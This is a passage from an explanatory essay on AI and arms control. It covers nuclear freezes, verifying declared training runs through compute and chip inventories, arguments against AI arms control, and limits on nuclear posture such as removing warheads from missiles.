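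Navies could learn in peacetime whether a rival's boats usually follow such a rule, because the two sides would meet often, but they could not be sure the boats would still follow it after the next software update. Firebreaks are better suited to preventing a war than to restraining one, because in a war the side that removed the pause would fire more shots.

The Arms Control Association proposes that the five recognised nuclear powers freeze the size of their nuclear forces and add no warheads to their existing long-range missiles and bombers. A freeze is simple because negotiators do not have to work out how many bombers are worth one submarine.

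The Arms Control Association reports that the United States, Russia and China are all seeking to upgrade their arsenals, including by deploying more long-range weapons. This is the main obstacle to new limits. A freeze would leave China with about a sixth as many warheads as either the United States or Russia, but it would also end China's build-up, as American officials say they want.

AI companies could act sooner than governments. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) argues that a company's decision to release a model can affect weapons of mass destruction before diplomats have written any rules. In April 2026 more than 100 experts met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had debated the risks of gene-splicing in 1975. The organisers then published seven principles, including human control over the use of nuclear weapons and a duty on AI developers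 to help manage risks in advance. They plan a second conference for April 2027.

A company's restrictions on its own model are not an arms control agreement, because nobody else has accepted them. They could become one if several companies and governments adopted the same thresholds and let outsiders test the models. The Pentagon's decision to drop Anthropic's model over its restrictions suggests that even these shared controls would do little to restrain a state.

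### Can anyone check computing power?

Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to develop tools for inspectors, as physicists did for nuclear treaties. Inspectors might examine a model's training data, code and logs using methods that keep most of the contents secret. Governments might also monitor the computing power that goes into military AI. Fujimoto and Benz hypothesize that more computing power makes military systems more dangerous in a fairly predictable way, but researchers still have to test this. The hypothesis seems more plausible for large planning systems than for drones, whose guidance software can run on a small chip.

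*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes an agreement under which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run (the process that produces a new model) above an agreed amount of computing. A joint body would compare the declarations with chip inventories and computer logs, and could ask to visit a site if they did not match. The agreement would give each side warning of what the other was doing, much as New START's notices did for missiles, but it would not cap anything.

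Large training runs are fairly visible because they need thousands of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity. But a rival could evade a computing threshold by hiding a data centre or dividing a run among several firms. It could also stay below the threshold by finding more efficient methods. If training became three times as efficient each year, a run at the threshold would achieve after two years what had once taken nine times as much computing. Some models also improve when they use more computing for each answer, without any new training run to declare.

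Inspections would also risk exposing secrets, because logs that show whether a run was too large may reveal how a laboratory works or how quickly a country could mobilise its computers. Daley describes a vicious circle in which a government afraid of spying restricts access, leaving more doubt about cheating. Opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI analysis can speed up this circle by extracting more secrets from the same logs.

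Science cannot determine how much checking is enough. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Neither number came from a calculation of what inspectors needed. The two governments could not agree, so they signed a treaty that left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspection. Daley recommends that engineers from both countries test monitoring methods together before the governments harden their positions. Scientists spent two decades designing the monitoring system for the later test ban, which would be far too slow for AI.

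Such an agreement also needs two willing governments. Daley assumes for the sake of argument that both are willing, but Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little sign in June of an American-Chinese agreement on AI arms control.

### The case against limiting AI

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject arms control for AI. They think it is a "category error" to treat AI as a kind of weapon that states can count and cap. The same model can write a legal brief, write a fraudulent email and help design a protein without any change that an inspector could see. Countries compete over chips, electricity, engineers and trained models, and Dodge and Hochberg think none of these is suited to inspections or ceilings. They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote this part of their article, from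 ideas they worked out with it.

They also argue that agreed limits favour countries that evade them. American courts and companies would enforce a treaty against the United States, they say, while China's ruling party would make sure Chinese laboratories ignored it. They compare this with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's record of breaking arms control agreements. They think China would gain even without cheating, because it is behind in advanced models and chips and benefits from anything that slows the leader. Sharing civilian technology under an agreement could also aid weapons work, as some of the nuclear help given under President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme did.

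Dodge and Hochberg argue that the United States should move as fast as possible and deny its rivals chips, chip-making tools, software and cloud computing. They cite estimates that the US advantage could last five to ten years.

Their warning about cheating is strongest if a small lead in AI could become permanent and decisive, because the honest side could then lose everything before it detected a violation. Daley accepts this and thinks an agreement is plausible only if neither side expects a short lead to last. Cheating is much less dangerous under a warhead cap. If Arvia hid 50 warheads above a limit of 1,550, Belmark's submarines could still retaliate.

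Dodge and Hochberg's alternative, export controls, has some of the same problems as a treaty. To keep chips from China, American officials must know where the chips are and who is using them, just as treaty inspectors would. Dodge and Hochberg describe smuggling through Singapore and Chinese organisations that sought access to restricted chips over the internet. If such evasion makes a treaty unworkable, it also weakens export controls. Export controls do have an advantage over a treaty, because the United States and its allies can impose them without China's consent. But they do nothing to stop either country from attaching AI to its own nuclear forces.

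### Rules for uses and postures

Limits can apply to what states do instead of the software they use. States banned the use of gas in war without banning chemistry. They could likewise forbid attacks on one another's warning satellites, or require a human order before any nuclear launch, and leave everyone free to develop AI. Such rules don't require anyone to classify a model, so they largely avoid Dodge and Hochberg's objection that a model's use can change between morning and evening.

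Rules on how weapons may be used, however, have a poor record in wartime. Before the Second World War, states tried to restrict submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of cities, but they abandoned both restrictions once complying became a military disadvantage. Scharre and Lamberth found that complete bans usually last longer than rules that allow a weapon only in some circumstances. They also found that complicated rules work better in peacetime than in war. These findings favour limits on posture, meaning how a state deploys its weapons and how quickly it could fire them, since inspectors can check these before a war begins.

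For example, the United States and Russia could take the warheads off their land-based missiles and store them some distance away. A president who now has about 12 minutes to decide whether to launch those missiles would have hours or days, however fast the warning software worked. Inspectors could choose a missile at random, as they did under New START, and would only have to confirm that it carried no warheads. Either country could cheat by keeping a few missiles armed, but to rearm hundreds it would have to move hundreds of warheads past satellites and inspectors.

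In a crisis, both sides might hurry to put the warheads back on their missiles, and the side that finished first might be tempted to strike. The temptation would be weaker if both kept armed missiles on submarines at sea.
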